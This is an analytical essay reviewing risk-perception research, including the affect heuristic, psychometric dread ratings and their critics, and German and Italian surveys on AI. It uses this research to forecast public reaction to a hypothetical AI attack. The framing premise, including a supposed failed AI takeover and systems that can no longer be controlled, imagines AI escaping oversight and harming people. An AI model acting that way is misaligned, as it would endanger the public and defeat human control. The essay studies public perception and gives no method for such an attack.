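The benefits of an X-ray are easy to see. Someone with a sore wrist finds out within minutes whether it is broken, and the same person receives the radiation. A reactor produces the same electricity as any other power station, so its customers don't notice its benefits. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, observe that people tend to see X-rays, like vaccines and antibiotics, as very beneficial and not very risky.

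The comparison between X-rays and nuclear power suggests that people could be terrified of one use of AI and relaxed about another. But the two technologies differ in too many ways to tell how much of the gap in fear is due to benefits or familiarity. An X-ray machine cannot make a city uninhabitable, and respondents in *Rating the Risks* also judged X-rays less catastrophic and less likely to be fatal than nuclear power.

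Comparing many hazards can partly separate these influences. Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, reanalyzed ratings that Slovic and his colleagues had collected in the late 1970s, in which 175 people judged 90 items. They used regression on 84 of the items to estimate how strongly each quality was associated with dread when the other qualities were held constant. The ratings included economic benefit (jobs, income and productivity) and personal benefit (pleasures such as entertainment, intellectual stimulation and company).

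The table gives the results for five of the six qualities in their final model, omitting how soon the harm comes. Each number is the change in dread or perceived risk, in standard deviations, when the quality rises by one standard deviation.

| Quality of the hazard | Dread | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to future generations | +0.57 | +0.77 |
| Personal benefit | −0.38 | −0.19 |
| Economic benefit | −0.28 | −0.14 |
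| Catastrophic potential | +0.21 | −0.10 (not significant) |
| Expected deaths per year | +0.05 (not significant) | +0.37 |

Both kinds of benefit were associated with lower dread, and personal benefit mattered more than the number of deaths people expected. Personal benefit also reduced perceived risk much more for technologies than for products or activities. Gregory and Mendelsohn concluded that people's risk ratings are "net" ratings, from which they have already subtracted some of the benefit.

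The results gave less support to the rest of the argument. When each quality was considered alone, people clearly dreaded hazards less if they were voluntary or old. Both effects almost disappeared once the model included the hazards' other qualities. Gregory and Mendelsohn suggest that voluntariness may stand in for personal benefit or fairness, since people tend to choose things they enjoy. If so, dread of AI would depend much more on whether people benefited from it than on whether they had chosen to use it or had used it for years.

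By a rough calculation from the model, people who rated AI one standard deviation above the average hazard on both kinds of benefit would dread it 0.66 standard deviations less than if they rated its benefits as average. If an attack then raised their ratings of AI's catastrophic potential and its threat to future generations by one standard deviation each, dread would rise by 0.78 standard deviations, so the benefits would offset most of the increase. But a failed takeover might well raise those two ratings by more than one standard deviation, and a regression across 84 hazards cannot show how feelings about a single hazard change over time.

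Gregory and Mendelsohn also left out terrorism and warfare because they considered these inherently dangerous and outside the usual concerns of risk managers. Their results are about things people use. Nobody benefits from an attack, so the benefits of AI could soften people's feelings about the technology but hardly their feelings about the attack.

### One feeling behind two judgements

The more beneficial a hazard seems to people, the less risky they usually think it is. This is odd, because a careful person could rate both the pleasure of a motorcycle ride and the chance of dying on one as high. In reality, risk and benefit probably tend to rise together, because societies get rid of things that are dangerous and useless.

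Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, measured the inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit in two ways and found it with both. The relation was linked to each person's overall opinion of the activity or technology. People who liked something tended to rate its benefits high and its risks low, and people who disliked it did the opposite.

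The proposed explanation is the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge both the risks and the benefits of something by whether it feels good or bad. Consulting a feeling about pesticides is much quicker than going through the arguments. But people could also have produced the 1994 result by deliberately weighing the risks against the benefits and giving the balance as their answer to both questions.

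Finucane and colleagues tried to tell these explanations apart by hurrying people. Weighing things up takes time, so a deadline should weaken the relation if it came from deliberate calculation and strengthen it if it came from a gut feeling. They asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, chemical plants and mobile phones. About half had 5.2 seconds per item, and the rest had no time limit.

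The negative correlation between risk and benefit ratings was stronger under time pressure. When the researchers calculated a correlation across students for each item, the average was −0.37 with the deadline and −0.12 without it. For nuclear power plants, the correlation was −0.30 with the deadline and −0.07 without. When they calculated a correlation across items for each student, the averages were −0.45 and −0.33, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

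This is fairly weak evidence. The sample was small, and the deadline made little difference to how long people thought. Dividing the total times by the number of items gives about 4.4 seconds per rating for the hurried students and 5.5 for the others. An extra second is probably too little time to weigh the pros and cons of water fluoridation carefully.

A second experiment in the same paper tested the idea more directly, by giving people information about either a technology's risks or its benefits and checking whether this changed their judgement of the other. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated it with 1,552 people, half from the United States and half from the United Kingdom. Participants rated the risk and benefit of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, then read a short text about each technology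 and rated it again. Depending on the participant's group, all three texts emphasised high risk, low risk, high benefit or low benefit. For example, the low-benefit text on natural gas said that gas cannot replace electricity for lighting or refrigerators, and did not mention explosions.

The affect heuristic predicts that good news about either risk or benefit will improve people's view of the other, and that bad news will worsen it. Three of the four kinds of text had the predicted effect.

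| What the text emphasised | What it left out | Average change in the rating it left out | Predicted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | −1.01 | Down |
| Low risk | Benefit | +0.74 | Up |
| High benefit | Risk | −0.62 | Down |
| Low benefit | Risk | −0.14 | Up |

These experiments are usually reported as a correlation between the changes in the two ratings, which was −0.74 in the original study, −0.87 in the American replication and −0.84 in the British one. The changes in the table, of about one point in ten at most, are a better guide to the size of the effect. The correlations make it sound larger because each rests on only 12 points, one for every combination of text and technology, and hides the variation between people.

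Neither version showed that feelings link people's judgments of risk and benefit. Efendic and colleagues point out that people may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good", which would produce the same pattern without emotion. Either way, the third row of the table supports the case for a milder reaction, because people who had just read about a technology's benefits thought it less risky.

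### How Germans judged 71 AI scenarios

None of these experiments involved AI. The best evidence on how people weigh AI's risks and benefits comes from *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 1,100 people recruited to represent the German population. Each participant rated 15 statements, drawn at random from a list of 71, about what AI would do or be in ten years. They rated how likely each scenario was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it was positive or negative overall. The scores run from −100 to +100.

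| In ten years, AI... | Risk | Benefit | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| supports me as a helper in my tasks | +2 | +29 | +18 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | +21 | +32 | +16 |
| independently drives automobiles | +36 | +22 | +4 |
| destroys many jobs | +49 | −14 | −34 |
| destroys humanity | +42 | −29 | −43 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +57 | −24 | −46 |
| is misused by criminals | +68 | −27 | −66 |
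| Average of all 71 scenarios | +35 | −5 | −20 |

In a regression across the 71 scenarios, benefit counted for more than risk in the overall judgement, with coefficients of +0.71 and −0.50. Together, the two explained 96 percent of the variation. Brauner and colleagues call these coefficients standardised, but they also fit the raw scores well, so ten more points of benefit add about seven points to the overall judgement and ten more points of risk take away about five. For AI that humans can no longer control, the coefficients give a score of −45.5, close to the actual average of −45.8.

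People thought self-driving cars, for example, were about as risky as the average scenario, but still viewed them slightly positively because they also thought them useful. If an attack made AI seem riskier but no less useful, people might still accept many of its uses.

There are two reasons for caution about the coefficients. First, if people judge both risk and benefit by a general feeling, then "useful", "risky" and "positive" all partly express that feeling, and the higher coefficient for benefit may only mean that "useful" is closer in meaning to "positive" than "risky" is to "negative". Second, although perceived benefits were strongly associated with positive ratings, people didn't see many benefits. The average benefit score was slightly below zero, and people rated only 16 of the 71 scenarios positively overall. Many of the scenarios were gloomy, however, so the averages are less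 informative about AI than the differences between scenarios.

The scores for the worst scenarios should also be read with caution. Respondents rated AI that destroys humanity as less risky for them personally than AI that decides court cases, which scored +65. They may have marked down the risk because they didn't expect the scenario to happen, or because they didn't think very hard about a one-line statement. Either way, a real attack would force them to think about something they could previously dismiss.

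### Experts, the public and China

The effect of familiarity may be clearest in people who know AI well. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), Brauner and colleagues put the same 71 scenarios to 119 academic AI experts and compared their answers with those of the German public. This time they also calculated how individuals weighed risk and benefit, using each person's average ratings instead of each scenario's. For the public, the coefficients were +0.70 for benefit and −0.36 for risk, so risk had about half the weight of benefit. For the experts, they were +0.62 and −0.20, so risk had about a third of the weight of benefit.

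The experts also saw less risk in the scenarios (+19, against +35 for the public) and more benefit (+15, against −5). Familiarity making people calmer would explain this, but so equally would people who like AI going into AI research. The researchers recruited the experts through their own networks and by email. Most of the experts worked in Germany, and 11 claimed only basic knowledge of the field.

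The experts gave AI beyond human control an overall score of −51, slightly worse than the public's −46, and AI that destroys humanity −81, against the public's −43. But they thought both scenarios were much less likely than the public did. An attack would be evidence against that belief, so it might alarm the people who had been calmest about AI.

Perceived benefit may not carry more weight than perceived risk everywhere. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner et al., 2024) compared 52 people in Germany with 60 in China. The German coefficients were +0.72 for benefit and −0.34 for risk, while the Chinese ones were almost equal in size, at +0.48 and −0.46. The Chinese participants were more positive about AI overall (+20, against −12 for the Germans), but a given increase in perceived risk went with a larger drop in their overall judgement. Both samples were small, young and well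 educated, and came from the researchers' personal contacts. Each person rated only 15 scenarios, so about a dozen people in each country judged each one. The results are only a reason to doubt that the German pattern is universal.

### Bad news about risk can reduce the benefits

AI's benefits might do less to limit fear after an attack, because people judge how useful a technology is partly by how they feel about it, a tendency called the affect heuristic. If an attack made people feel worse about AI, they might also start to think of it as less useful. The argument so far depends on their view of its benefits staying the same.

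The replication by Efendic and colleagues supports this reply. Reading about high risk lowered people's ratings of benefit by 1.01 points, while reading about high benefit lowered their ratings of risk by only 0.62. After an attack, the public would hear a lot about AI's risks, and reminders of its benefits might not undo the effect.

The weight of benefit in people's overall judgement of AI, which seemed to be good news for AI, would make the damage worse if an attack also lowered AI's judged benefit. The German coefficients suggest by how much. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack raised the perceived risk of AI by 20 points. If judged benefit stayed the same, the overall judgement would fall by about 10 points. If judged benefit also fell by 20 points, the overall judgement would fall by another 14, for a total of 24.

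Judged benefit might not fall that far. Few participants in the experiment can have had much first-hand evidence about the benefits of nuclear power or food preservatives, so a short text could easily influence them. The participants also gave their second ratings straight after reading, so the experiment cannot show how long the change would last. A nurse who saves an hour a day by dictating notes to an AI system would still know that after hearing news of an attack. Judged benefit would probably hold up fairly well among people who use AI a lot, but it could fall sharply among those who have never found a use for it, because they have no such experience to draw on.

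People who kept using AI might still want it much more tightly controlled. Drivers accept licences, speed limits, crash tests and compulsory insurance, and very few think that needing a car is a reason to abolish the rules. The benefits of AI are therefore a better reason to doubt that it would be banned than to doubt that it would be regulated. When Brauner and colleagues asked the German public what AI governance should focus on most, 45 percent chose human control and supervision, compared with 13 percent for transparency.

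### Fear of AI or fear of one kind of system

The ratings of X-rays and of the 71 scenarios both suggest that people can fear one use of a technology without fearing the rest. After an attack, people might turn sharply against AI systems that act on their own and have access to power grids or laboratories, but still trust software that reads mammograms.

People may find it harder, though, to separate familiar uses of AI from feared ones. An X-ray machine cannot turn into a reactor, but the same AI model can help with homework and operate a computer on its own. If the systems that carried out the attack were copies of a model that millions of people used, those people would have reason to wonder whether the one on their phone was dangerous too. A specialised system from an unknown company would be easier to regard as separate from the AI they use.

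To tell which kind of fear an attack had caused, researchers would need ratings of several uses of AI from the same people before and after it. The German scenarios could serve as a starting point. If people feared only one kind of system, their ratings of uncontrollable AI would get worse while those of medical diagnosis and everyday assistance stayed about the same. If they had come to fear AI in general, their ratings of all uses would fall, including the judged benefits of systems that had nothing to do with the attack. Including something unrelated, such as nuclear power, would help because a frightened public might rate everything as riskier for a while.

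Usage records would be a useful check on surveys, because someone may say in a survey that AI is dangerous and useless and still use a chatbot to plan meals. But continued use would not prove that people felt safe. They may use AI because their employer requires it or because rivals who use it would otherwise gain an advantage.

A single survey question about "AI" could not show whether benefits and familiarity limit the fear, because an attack might change what the word brings to mind. Someone who used to think of a writing assistant might now think of the attack and rate "AI" much lower, even if their opinion of the assistant hadn't changed.

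## The case that dread ratings are a poor guide to political demands

Predictions of an extreme reaction and of a milder one both rely on hazard ratings as evidence about politics. Critics of the psychometric paradigm doubt that the ratings can support either forecast. They object to the statistics, and they also argue that people can find something frightening without wanting a law against it.

### Predicting hazards and predicting people

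The classic studies averaged everyone's ratings of each hazard before looking for patterns. This can make the link between dread and perceived risk look much stronger than it is for individuals. Suppose four people rate three hazards from 1 to 7, first for dread and then for risk. The ratings are invented.

| Person | Bicycles (dread, risk) | Large dams (dread, risk) | Nuclear reactors (dread, risk) |
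|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1, 1 | 3, 4 | 5, 5 |
| Ben | 1, 3 | 3, 6 | 5, 7 |
| Carla | 3, 1 | 5, 4 | 7, 5 |
| David | 3, 3 | 5, 6 | 7, 7 |
| Average | 2, 2 | 4, 5 | 6, 6 |

Across the three hazards, average dread and average risk correlate at 0.96. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one set of scores that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. Here that share is 92 percent, so dread seems to explain almost all the variation in average risk.

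Anna and Ben dread reactors equally, but Ben rates them two points riskier. Carla and David dread reactors more than Anna and Ben do, yet Carla gives the same risk rating as Anna, and David the same as Ben. Across these four people, the correlation between dread and risk ratings is zero for reactors, for bicycles and for dams. But each person gives higher risk ratings to the hazards they dread more. We can therefore use a person's dread ratings to tell which hazard they find riskiest, but not to tell who finds reactors riskiest.

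Lennart Sjöberg, a psychologist at the Stockholm School of Economics, argued for years that the psychometric scales explain less than claimed. Sjöberg (1996), in *A discussion of the limitations of the psychometric and cultural theory approaches*, found that they explained only about 20 percent of the variance in perceived risk, and even less of the variance in how acceptable people found a risk. He called the higher figures claimed for the method a "statistical illusion" that came from analysing averages.

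In *Integrating sociological and psychological approaches to public perceptions of environmental risks*, Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1996) asked 131 residents of Norwich, England, to rate 13 hazards on nine qualities similar to those in the 1978 study. The residents also judged, among other things, how risky and how unacceptable each hazard was. When the researchers averaged the residents' answers for each hazard, dread correlated with unacceptability at 0.95. When they compared individuals' answers about one hazard at a time, the correlation ranged from 0.58 for ozone depletion to 0.17 for war, and was 0.24 for terrorism.

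The next table shows how much of the difference between people all nine qualities explained together, in percent.

| Hazard | Riskiness | Expected deaths | Unacceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | 21 | 11 | 50 |
| Nuclear power | 34 | 26 | 42 |
| Genetic engineering | 32 | 15 | 36 |
| Terrorism | 22 | 19 | 23 |
| Car driving | 26 | 23 | 19 |
| War | 6 | 13 | 13 |
| Average of all 13 hazards | 24 | 20 | 30 |

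The averages in the last row are not far from Sjöberg's 20 percent. In Norwich, though, the qualities explained unacceptability better than they explained riskiness, while Sjöberg found the opposite.

The low figures for terrorism and war are a problem for forecasting the reaction to an AI attack, which would have more in common with terrorism and war than with ozone depletion. The figures may be low partly because most residents agreed that war and terrorism were unacceptable, which left few differences to explain. But this doesn't account for the 6 percent for the riskiness of war, because answers to that question were spread across the whole scale.

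Marris, Langford and colleagues (1997), in *Exploring the "Psychometric Paradigm"*, drew a milder conclusion than Sjöberg did. Some strong correlations between qualities disappeared when they analysed individual answers. But for most qualities, people who gave a hazard a worse score also tended to think it riskier, as the psychometric paradigm implies. This pattern held especially well for dread, severity and harm to future generations. Fairness did badly. Its correlation with unacceptability was 0.78 when answers were averaged, but between 0.02 and 0.23 when individual answers were compared for single hazards.

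There is also a good reply to the charge of illusion. Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, noticed that critics had usually stopped averaging and switched from comparing hazards to comparing people at the same time. When they made the two changes separately in a study in Santiago, Chile, each reduced the share of explained variance by a similar amount.

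The invented ratings show the same thing. Dread explains 92 percent of the variance in risk across the three averages, but 50 percent across the 12 individual pairs of ratings. It explains none of the variance among people's ratings of a single hazard. The first drop comes from individual variation that the averages had hidden, and the second comes from comparing people rather than hazards.

Dread ratings could predict whether the public would fear an AI attack more than a reactor accident even if they predicted individuals badly, because that is a question about averages. Predicting who would want AI banned, and whether they would be a majority, depends on explaining differences between people, and even for ozone depletion half of the variance is unexplained.

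### One factor, two factors or three

The second objection is that dread risk and unknown risk may not be the right summary of the ratings. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, tested this with the Basel Risk Norms, which are ratings of 1,004 possible sources of risk, including vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence. In one group, 1,506 people each rated how risky or safe 100 items were, while 2,360 people in another group each rated 20 items on the nine classic scales.

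Together the nine scales predicted 81.8 percent of the variance in average perceived risk. Hussain and colleagues tested the predictions on items they had not used to fit the model, which makes the result more convincing than a close fit to 30 hazards. But one group judged the risks and another judged the qualities, so the data cannot show whether a person who dreads something also thinks it risky.

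The two-factor map did less well. The first component, which combined scales such as dread and fatality, had a correlation of 0.82 with perceived risk, so it explained about 67 percent of the variance in perceived risk on its own. The second component captured only slightly more of the variation in the ratings than the third, fourth or fifth did, and it did not match unknown risk. Some of the scales that should have defined unknown risk, such as newness, were at least as closely related to the first component as to the second.

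This weakens one argument for expecting an extreme reaction to an AI attack. Slovic had found that people find accidents most alarming as warnings when the hazard is both dreaded and unfamiliar. But if unfamiliarity is largely part of the same general sense of danger as dread, treating them as two separate reasons to expect an extreme reaction overstates the evidence.

The result may partly reflect the choice of items. Hussain and colleagues started from more than 10,000 common nouns and verbs and kept those that people or a computer model classified as possible risks, large or small. Items on such a list range from nearly harmless to deadly, so they will differ mainly in how bad they are. The 1978 list contained only activities and technologies, many of them useful, so other differences had more chance to show.

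A separate problem is that rating scales do not group the same way for every hazard. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) analysed Americans' ratings of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. In all four cases, catastrophic potential, gut-level dread and fatality formed one factor, and the two scales on what the public and scientists know formed another. But in two cases, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third.

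The Norwich survey gave a similar result. One factor reflected the kind of harm a hazard does, and another reflected how people are exposed to it, including whether they choose to be and whether the risk is fair. Gut-level dread was related to both. Marris and colleagues warned that 13 hazards were too few for a reliable analysis of nine scales, but the split between consequences and exposure makes sense, because someone can have no control over a risk that isn't very frightening.

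This affects the rough dread scores of the three invented AI attacks, which averaged five scales, including control and voluntariness. Averaging only catastrophic potential, dread and severity gives the failed takeover 6.7 and the pathogen 6.3, still ahead of nuclear power at 5.7. But the grid attack falls from 4.0 to 3.0, below the average hazard's 3.4, because its earlier score came mostly from people's inability to choose or control it. The prediction for a very deadly attack therefore holds with either set of scales, but the prediction for a small one depends on which set the researcher uses.

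### Worldviews and trust

A model can predict perceived risk very well without showing what causes it. Hussain and colleagues also built models that used only numerical summaries of how writers use a word and which other words people associate with it, without any ratings of dread, control or severity. The best of these explained 79.4 percent of the variance in perceived risk, nearly as much as the 81.8 percent explained by the nine scales. Adding the word associations to the nine scales raised the figure to 91.0 percent, so the scales had missed some of what predicts perceived risk.

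Sjöberg (2000), in *Factors in Risk Perception*, argued that the psychometric model had left out whether people see a hazard as unnatural, and reported that adding this quality improved the model considerably. He also proposed a different model, based on a person's attitude to the hazard, general sensitivity to risk and specific fear, which explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance, compared with 20 percent for the psychometric model. But his model may partly explain an opinion by measuring the same opinion twice, since a person who fears and dislikes nuclear power will almost inevitably call it risky.

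*Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (Sjöberg, 2002) identifies "tampering with nature" as an important influence on whether people accept a technology. An engineered virus would clearly fit that description, but it is harder to say whether people would see software that attacks a power grid as unnatural or merely dangerous.

Other researchers look for the causes of fear in society. Cultural theory, which the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied to risk in 1982, holds that people fear whatever threatens the kind of social order they prefer. The theory distinguishes four outlooks:

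- **Egalitarians** want equality and distrust concentrated power, so they should worry about nuclear power and large companies.
- **Hierarchists** value authority and order, so they should worry about crime and terrorism and trust officially approved technologies.
- **Individualists** want freedom to compete and bargain, and should worry more about regulation than about pollution.
- **Fatalists** feel that others make the rules and that they have little influence over what happens.

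Marris and colleagues tested this in Norwich with a questionnaire that asked, for example, whether the rich should pay more tax and whether young people need more discipline. Of their 25 predictions about which outlooks would go with which fears, 18 came out as expected. Egalitarians were more worried about nuclear power, and hierarchists about mugging and terrorism. But the outlooks explained at most 14 percent of the variance in risk perceptions, compared with up to 50 percent for the nine qualities. The outlooks were also a poor way to classify people, because only 14 percent of the residents scored above the midpoint on exactly one of them.

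Sjöberg thought cultural theory might do better in the United States, where its questionnaire came from. For *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception* (Sjöberg, 1998), he surveyed 141 members of a church organisation in Fresno, California. He noted that in earlier, mostly European work, the outlooks had explained only about 5 percent of the variance, or 7 percent after correction for unreliable measurement. In Fresno, more than half of the correlations between the outlooks and 36 concerns about society were statistically significant, but their pattern was almost the same as for an ordinary scale of liberal and conservative opinions. This suggests that cultural theory may largely be another measure of people's politics, which is one reason to compare parties in the 2026 polls.

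Politics may still matter despite the small percentages, because people's outlooks may influence the ratings themselves. Egalitarians in Norwich gave nuclear power higher scores for dread, catastrophic potential, involuntariness and harm to future generations. Hierarchists gave mugging and terrorism higher scores for catastrophic potential. In such cases, dread may predict opposition without causing it, since a person's politics could produce both.

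People with different politics may also have different hazards in mind when they rate the same risk. In Norwich, individualists seemed to associate driving with accidents, whereas egalitarians seemed to associate it with exhaust fumes and new roads. Egalitarians could see an AI attack as proof that technology companies have too much power, while hierarchists could see it as a breakdown of order. Both groups might rate it as extremely dreaded, but egalitarians might then demand that the companies be broken up and hierarchists that the security services be given more authority.

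Cultural cognition is a later version of cultural theory that deals with how individuals think. Its central claim is that people tend to accept evidence that suits their group's values and dismiss evidence that doesn't. Its main advocate, Yale law professor Dan Kahan, argued in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* that it can help make sense of individual differences in risk perception whether or not it is the correct reading of Douglas and Wildavsky.

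Kahan, Slovic and three colleagues tested whether people with different values react differently to the same information, in an experiment on nanotechnology published in 2009. Most of the more than 1,800 Americans who took part had heard little or nothing about it. Those who received no information had similar opinions whatever their values. Among those who read a balanced account of the risks and benefits, people with individualist and hierarchical values saw more benefit, and people with egalitarian and communitarian values saw more risk. If AI followed this pattern, more information after an attack might divide the public instead of producing a shared demand. But it may not, because news of a massacre is very different from a balanced account of a harmless-sounding technology, and most people have already heard a lot about AI.

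Trust is a third explanation. People who cannot check a technology have to rely on the companies and officials in charge, so they may fear it more if they think those people are incompetent or dishonest. In Fresno, Sjöberg asked how well officials handled each of the 36 problems. Average distrust was related to a wider range of concerns than any other measure in the study. It correlated at 0.37 with concern about the dangers of technology and at 0.50 with concern about the power of big government and industry. The first correlation accounts for about 14 percent of the variance, so distrust helps explain concern about technology but leaves most of the variation unexplained. Distrust may also be partly a result of fear, since people who think a problem is serious have reason to think officials have handled it badly.

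Distrust can also change the meaning of the rating scales. Marris and colleagues asked discussion groups about risks that the people exposed to them don't know precisely. The same people said that it was better not to know, that they wanted to know more so they could protect themselves, and that companies and governments were deliberately hiding the danger. After an AI attack, a high score on this scale could mean that respondents find the technology mysterious or that they think its developers are lying, and these two beliefs would probably lead to different demands.

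### From a rating to a demand

Critics' most direct objection is that people can rate a hazard as frightening without wanting the government to act. When Slovic presented the maps in 1987, he wrote that their usefulness for predicting behaviour was not yet known. Studies since then have mostly compared questionnaire answers with each other, which is a weak test of political behaviour.

Even on questionnaires, how risky people think a hazard is can differ from how much they want done about it. At least 85 percent of the Norwich residents gave each of nuclear power, genetic engineering and sunbathing a riskiness score of 3 or more out of 5, but they disagreed about whether each was unacceptable. Times Higher Education's *Signed-up members of the at-risk register* estimates that the psychometric model explains perhaps 15 percent of the variance in individuals' tolerance of risks, or their demand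 for reducing them.

Participants in the American survey of 2013 also agreed less about demands than about risk. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), Fox-Glassman and Weber measured agreement of 0.37 on how risky the hazards were, but 0.21 and 0.28 in the two groups on how much safer they should become.

Natural disasters are also a problem for the view that dread leads to demands. Floods, hurricanes and earthquakes can kill many people at once, and nobody can stop an earthquake, yet Slovic notes in *The Risk Game* that these disasters generate relatively little public concern and little demand for protection. One plausible explanation is that nobody is to blame for them, whereas people could blame a developer for an AI attack.

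There is some evidence on the other side in Slovic's account of how public fears came to set the priorities of the US Environmental Protection Agency. Most of its budget had recently gone to hazardous waste, mainly because the public considered abandoned waste sites the country's worst environmental threat. The agency's experts were more worried about problems such as indoor air pollution. This shows that fear can influence public spending, but not that a dread score would have predicted it, since frightened residents also had visible waste sites to complain about and an agency to complain to.

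The 0.95 correlation in Norwich is probably the best evidence that dread and demands are connected. Hazards that people dreaded more, on average, were also less acceptable to them. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no clear link of this kind, perhaps because they asked the harder question of how many times safer each hazard should be, while Norwich residents only had to rate how unacceptable it was. But people can find a risk unacceptable without supporting a particular law or being willing to pay for it.

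### What held when researchers repeated the 1978 study

The psychometric paradigm has replicated better than many findings from the same period. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that the ranking of the 30 hazards by perceived risk had changed little in 35 years. The 1978 and 2013 rankings had a correlation of 0.83 for perceived risk and 0.91 for perceived benefit. Two factors again captured most of the variation in the nine scales (84 percent). The nine scales explained 82 percent of the variance in average perceived risk, almost exactly what Hussain and colleagues later found for a list more than 30 times as long.

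The details were less stable. Between 1978 and 2013, the share of variation explained by the main factor fell from 59 to 47 percent, while dread risk's share rose from 21 to 37 percent. Oddly, with the other qualities held constant, the Americans rated more controllable hazards as riskier, probably because the list includes smoking, handguns and driving. Dread and severity were each associated with higher perceived risk when considered alone, but neither had a clear effect once the model included the other qualities.

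The link between perceived risk and demands for safety, the political part of the original result, replicated least well. The share of judgements that a hazard should be safer also fell, from 50 to 26 percent. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that many of the hazards really had become safer, through regulation and better technology, and that League of Women Voters members in 1978 may have had stricter standards. If regulation was the reason, the ratings may not reflect demands that politicians had already met.

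The weak correlations found in 2013 between perceived risk and the desire for risk reduction are also imprecise because they are based on only 30 hazards. By a rough calculation, the 95 percent confidence interval for the larger correlation, 0.25, runs from −0.12 to 0.56. The data are therefore consistent with anything from no relation to a fairly strong one, though they make the 1978 correlation of 0.75 look too high for today.

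*The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies* (Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey, 2025) updated the list. It asked 382 people to rate 24 activities and technologies, nine of which reflected newer worries such as global warming and fake news on the internet. Dread risk and unknown risk appeared again in the average ratings, so the two factors can apparently describe hazards that didn't exist or attracted little attention in 1978. But individual answers gave only modest support for two factors. People who saw more benefit in an activity also saw much less risk in it, which supports the argument that benefits would limit the fear of AI.

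A further test is a registered replication, in which reviewers approve the plan before the researchers collect their data, making it harder to report only the favourable results. Chambers (2022), in *Understanding the relationship between the perception of risks and benefits*, recommended such a plan for repeating the 1978 study, with added questions about the pandemic. The recommendation concerned only the method, so it is no evidence for or against the original findings.

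Toby Wise, one of the reviewers, raised a problem that affects the whole literature. The first draft proposed 14 main hazards, and he calculated that comparing averages across 14 hazards would reliably detect only correlations of about 0.68 or stronger. Adding respondents would make each average more precise but wouldn't remove this limit, because there would still be only 14 hazards to compare.

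### Which uses of the ratings survive

The ratings are still a good way to compare how frightening a population finds different hazards. Averages suit that purpose, and the ranking of familiar hazards has lasted for decades. If people rated a described AI attack far above nuclear power and terrorism, that would be a reason to expect unusual alarm, however many factors underlie the ratings. The comparison would be most reliable with the separate scales, since a combined dread score can change considerably when control and voluntariness are no longer part of it.

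The ratings are much less useful for predicting who would support which policy. To predict that, researchers need each person's answers to questions about specific measures, as well as their politics, their trust in AI companies and government, and their beliefs about what caused the attack. One person could want a licensing law and another with the same dread score a total ban, and no question on the scales would distinguish them.

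Researchers could survey the same people before and after an AI attack and analyse the answers with multilevel models. Langford, Marris and colleagues (1999) used such models in *Simultaneous analysis of individual and aggregate responses in psychometric data* to study individual and average ratings together. Researchers could then estimate how much demand for regulation rises in the whole population, and whether it rises most among people whose dread has increased or just as much among those who are no more frightened than before.

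## How people rate AI against other hazards

The ratings are best at comparing how frightening a population finds different hazards. If people today already rate AI close to nuclear power, an attack would confirm an existing fear, but it would have to create most of the fear if they rate AI close to microwave ovens, which seemed unfamiliar but harmless around 1980. Surveys so far suggest that AI falls between the two. People find it unfamiliar and many worry about it, but there is little evidence that they dread it as they dread nuclear accidents.

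### AI in the Basel ratings

The Basel Risk Norms, by Hussain and colleagues, cover AI, nuclear energy and vaccination. The item ratings are in a separate public data file and the article gives none for AI, so it doesn't show whether people rated AI closer to nuclear energy or to vaccination.

Even if AI's row of ratings were available, a small gap between AI and nuclear energy would mean little. By a rough calculation from the sample sizes, about 150 people judged how risky each item was, but only about 47 rated it on each of the nine scales. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, which is plausible on a seven-point scale, two items' average ratings on one of those scales would have to differ by about 0.7 points for the gap to be unlikely to arise by chance.

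The ratings are also dated, because Hussain and colleagues finished collecting them on 10 October 2022, shortly before the public launch of ChatGPT. Many participants had presumably never knowingly talked to an AI system that could write an essay, and may have been thinking of films or voice assistants. The row would be most useful as a baseline if someone asked a similar sample the same questions now.

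The same researchers used their model of word use and word associations to estimate how risky people would find each word in some 15,000 BBC headlines, then averaged the estimates for each headline. The headlines with the highest scores were about subjects such as war, murder, attacks and crime. These scores can't replace new surveys about AI. They don't reflect word order, so "AI stops attack" and "Attack stops AI" would get the same score, and any headline about an AI attack would score high because of the word "attack", whatever people thought of AI.

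### Seven digital hazards in Italy

*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) reports an April 2025 survey of 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT. The workers rated the overall risk of seven digital hazards, including AI, from 1 to 7, then rated each hazard on five scales for dread risk and four for unknown risk.

| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread risk | Unknown risk |
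|---|---|---|---|
| Credential theft, identity theft, malware | Highest, near the top of the scale | High | Low |
| Phishing, sharing information on social media | In between | High | Low |
| Internet browsing | One of the two lowest | Moderate | Low |
| Generative AI | One of the two lowest | High | High |

AI was the only one of the seven hazards that was high on both the dread and unknown axes. Phishing and malware were also on the high-dread side of the map, though Carbone and colleagues describe dread as moderate for all seven. AI stood out on the unknown axis as the least familiar and most uncertain hazard. The list included no physical hazards, so the study cannot show whether the workers dreaded AI more or less than nuclear power.

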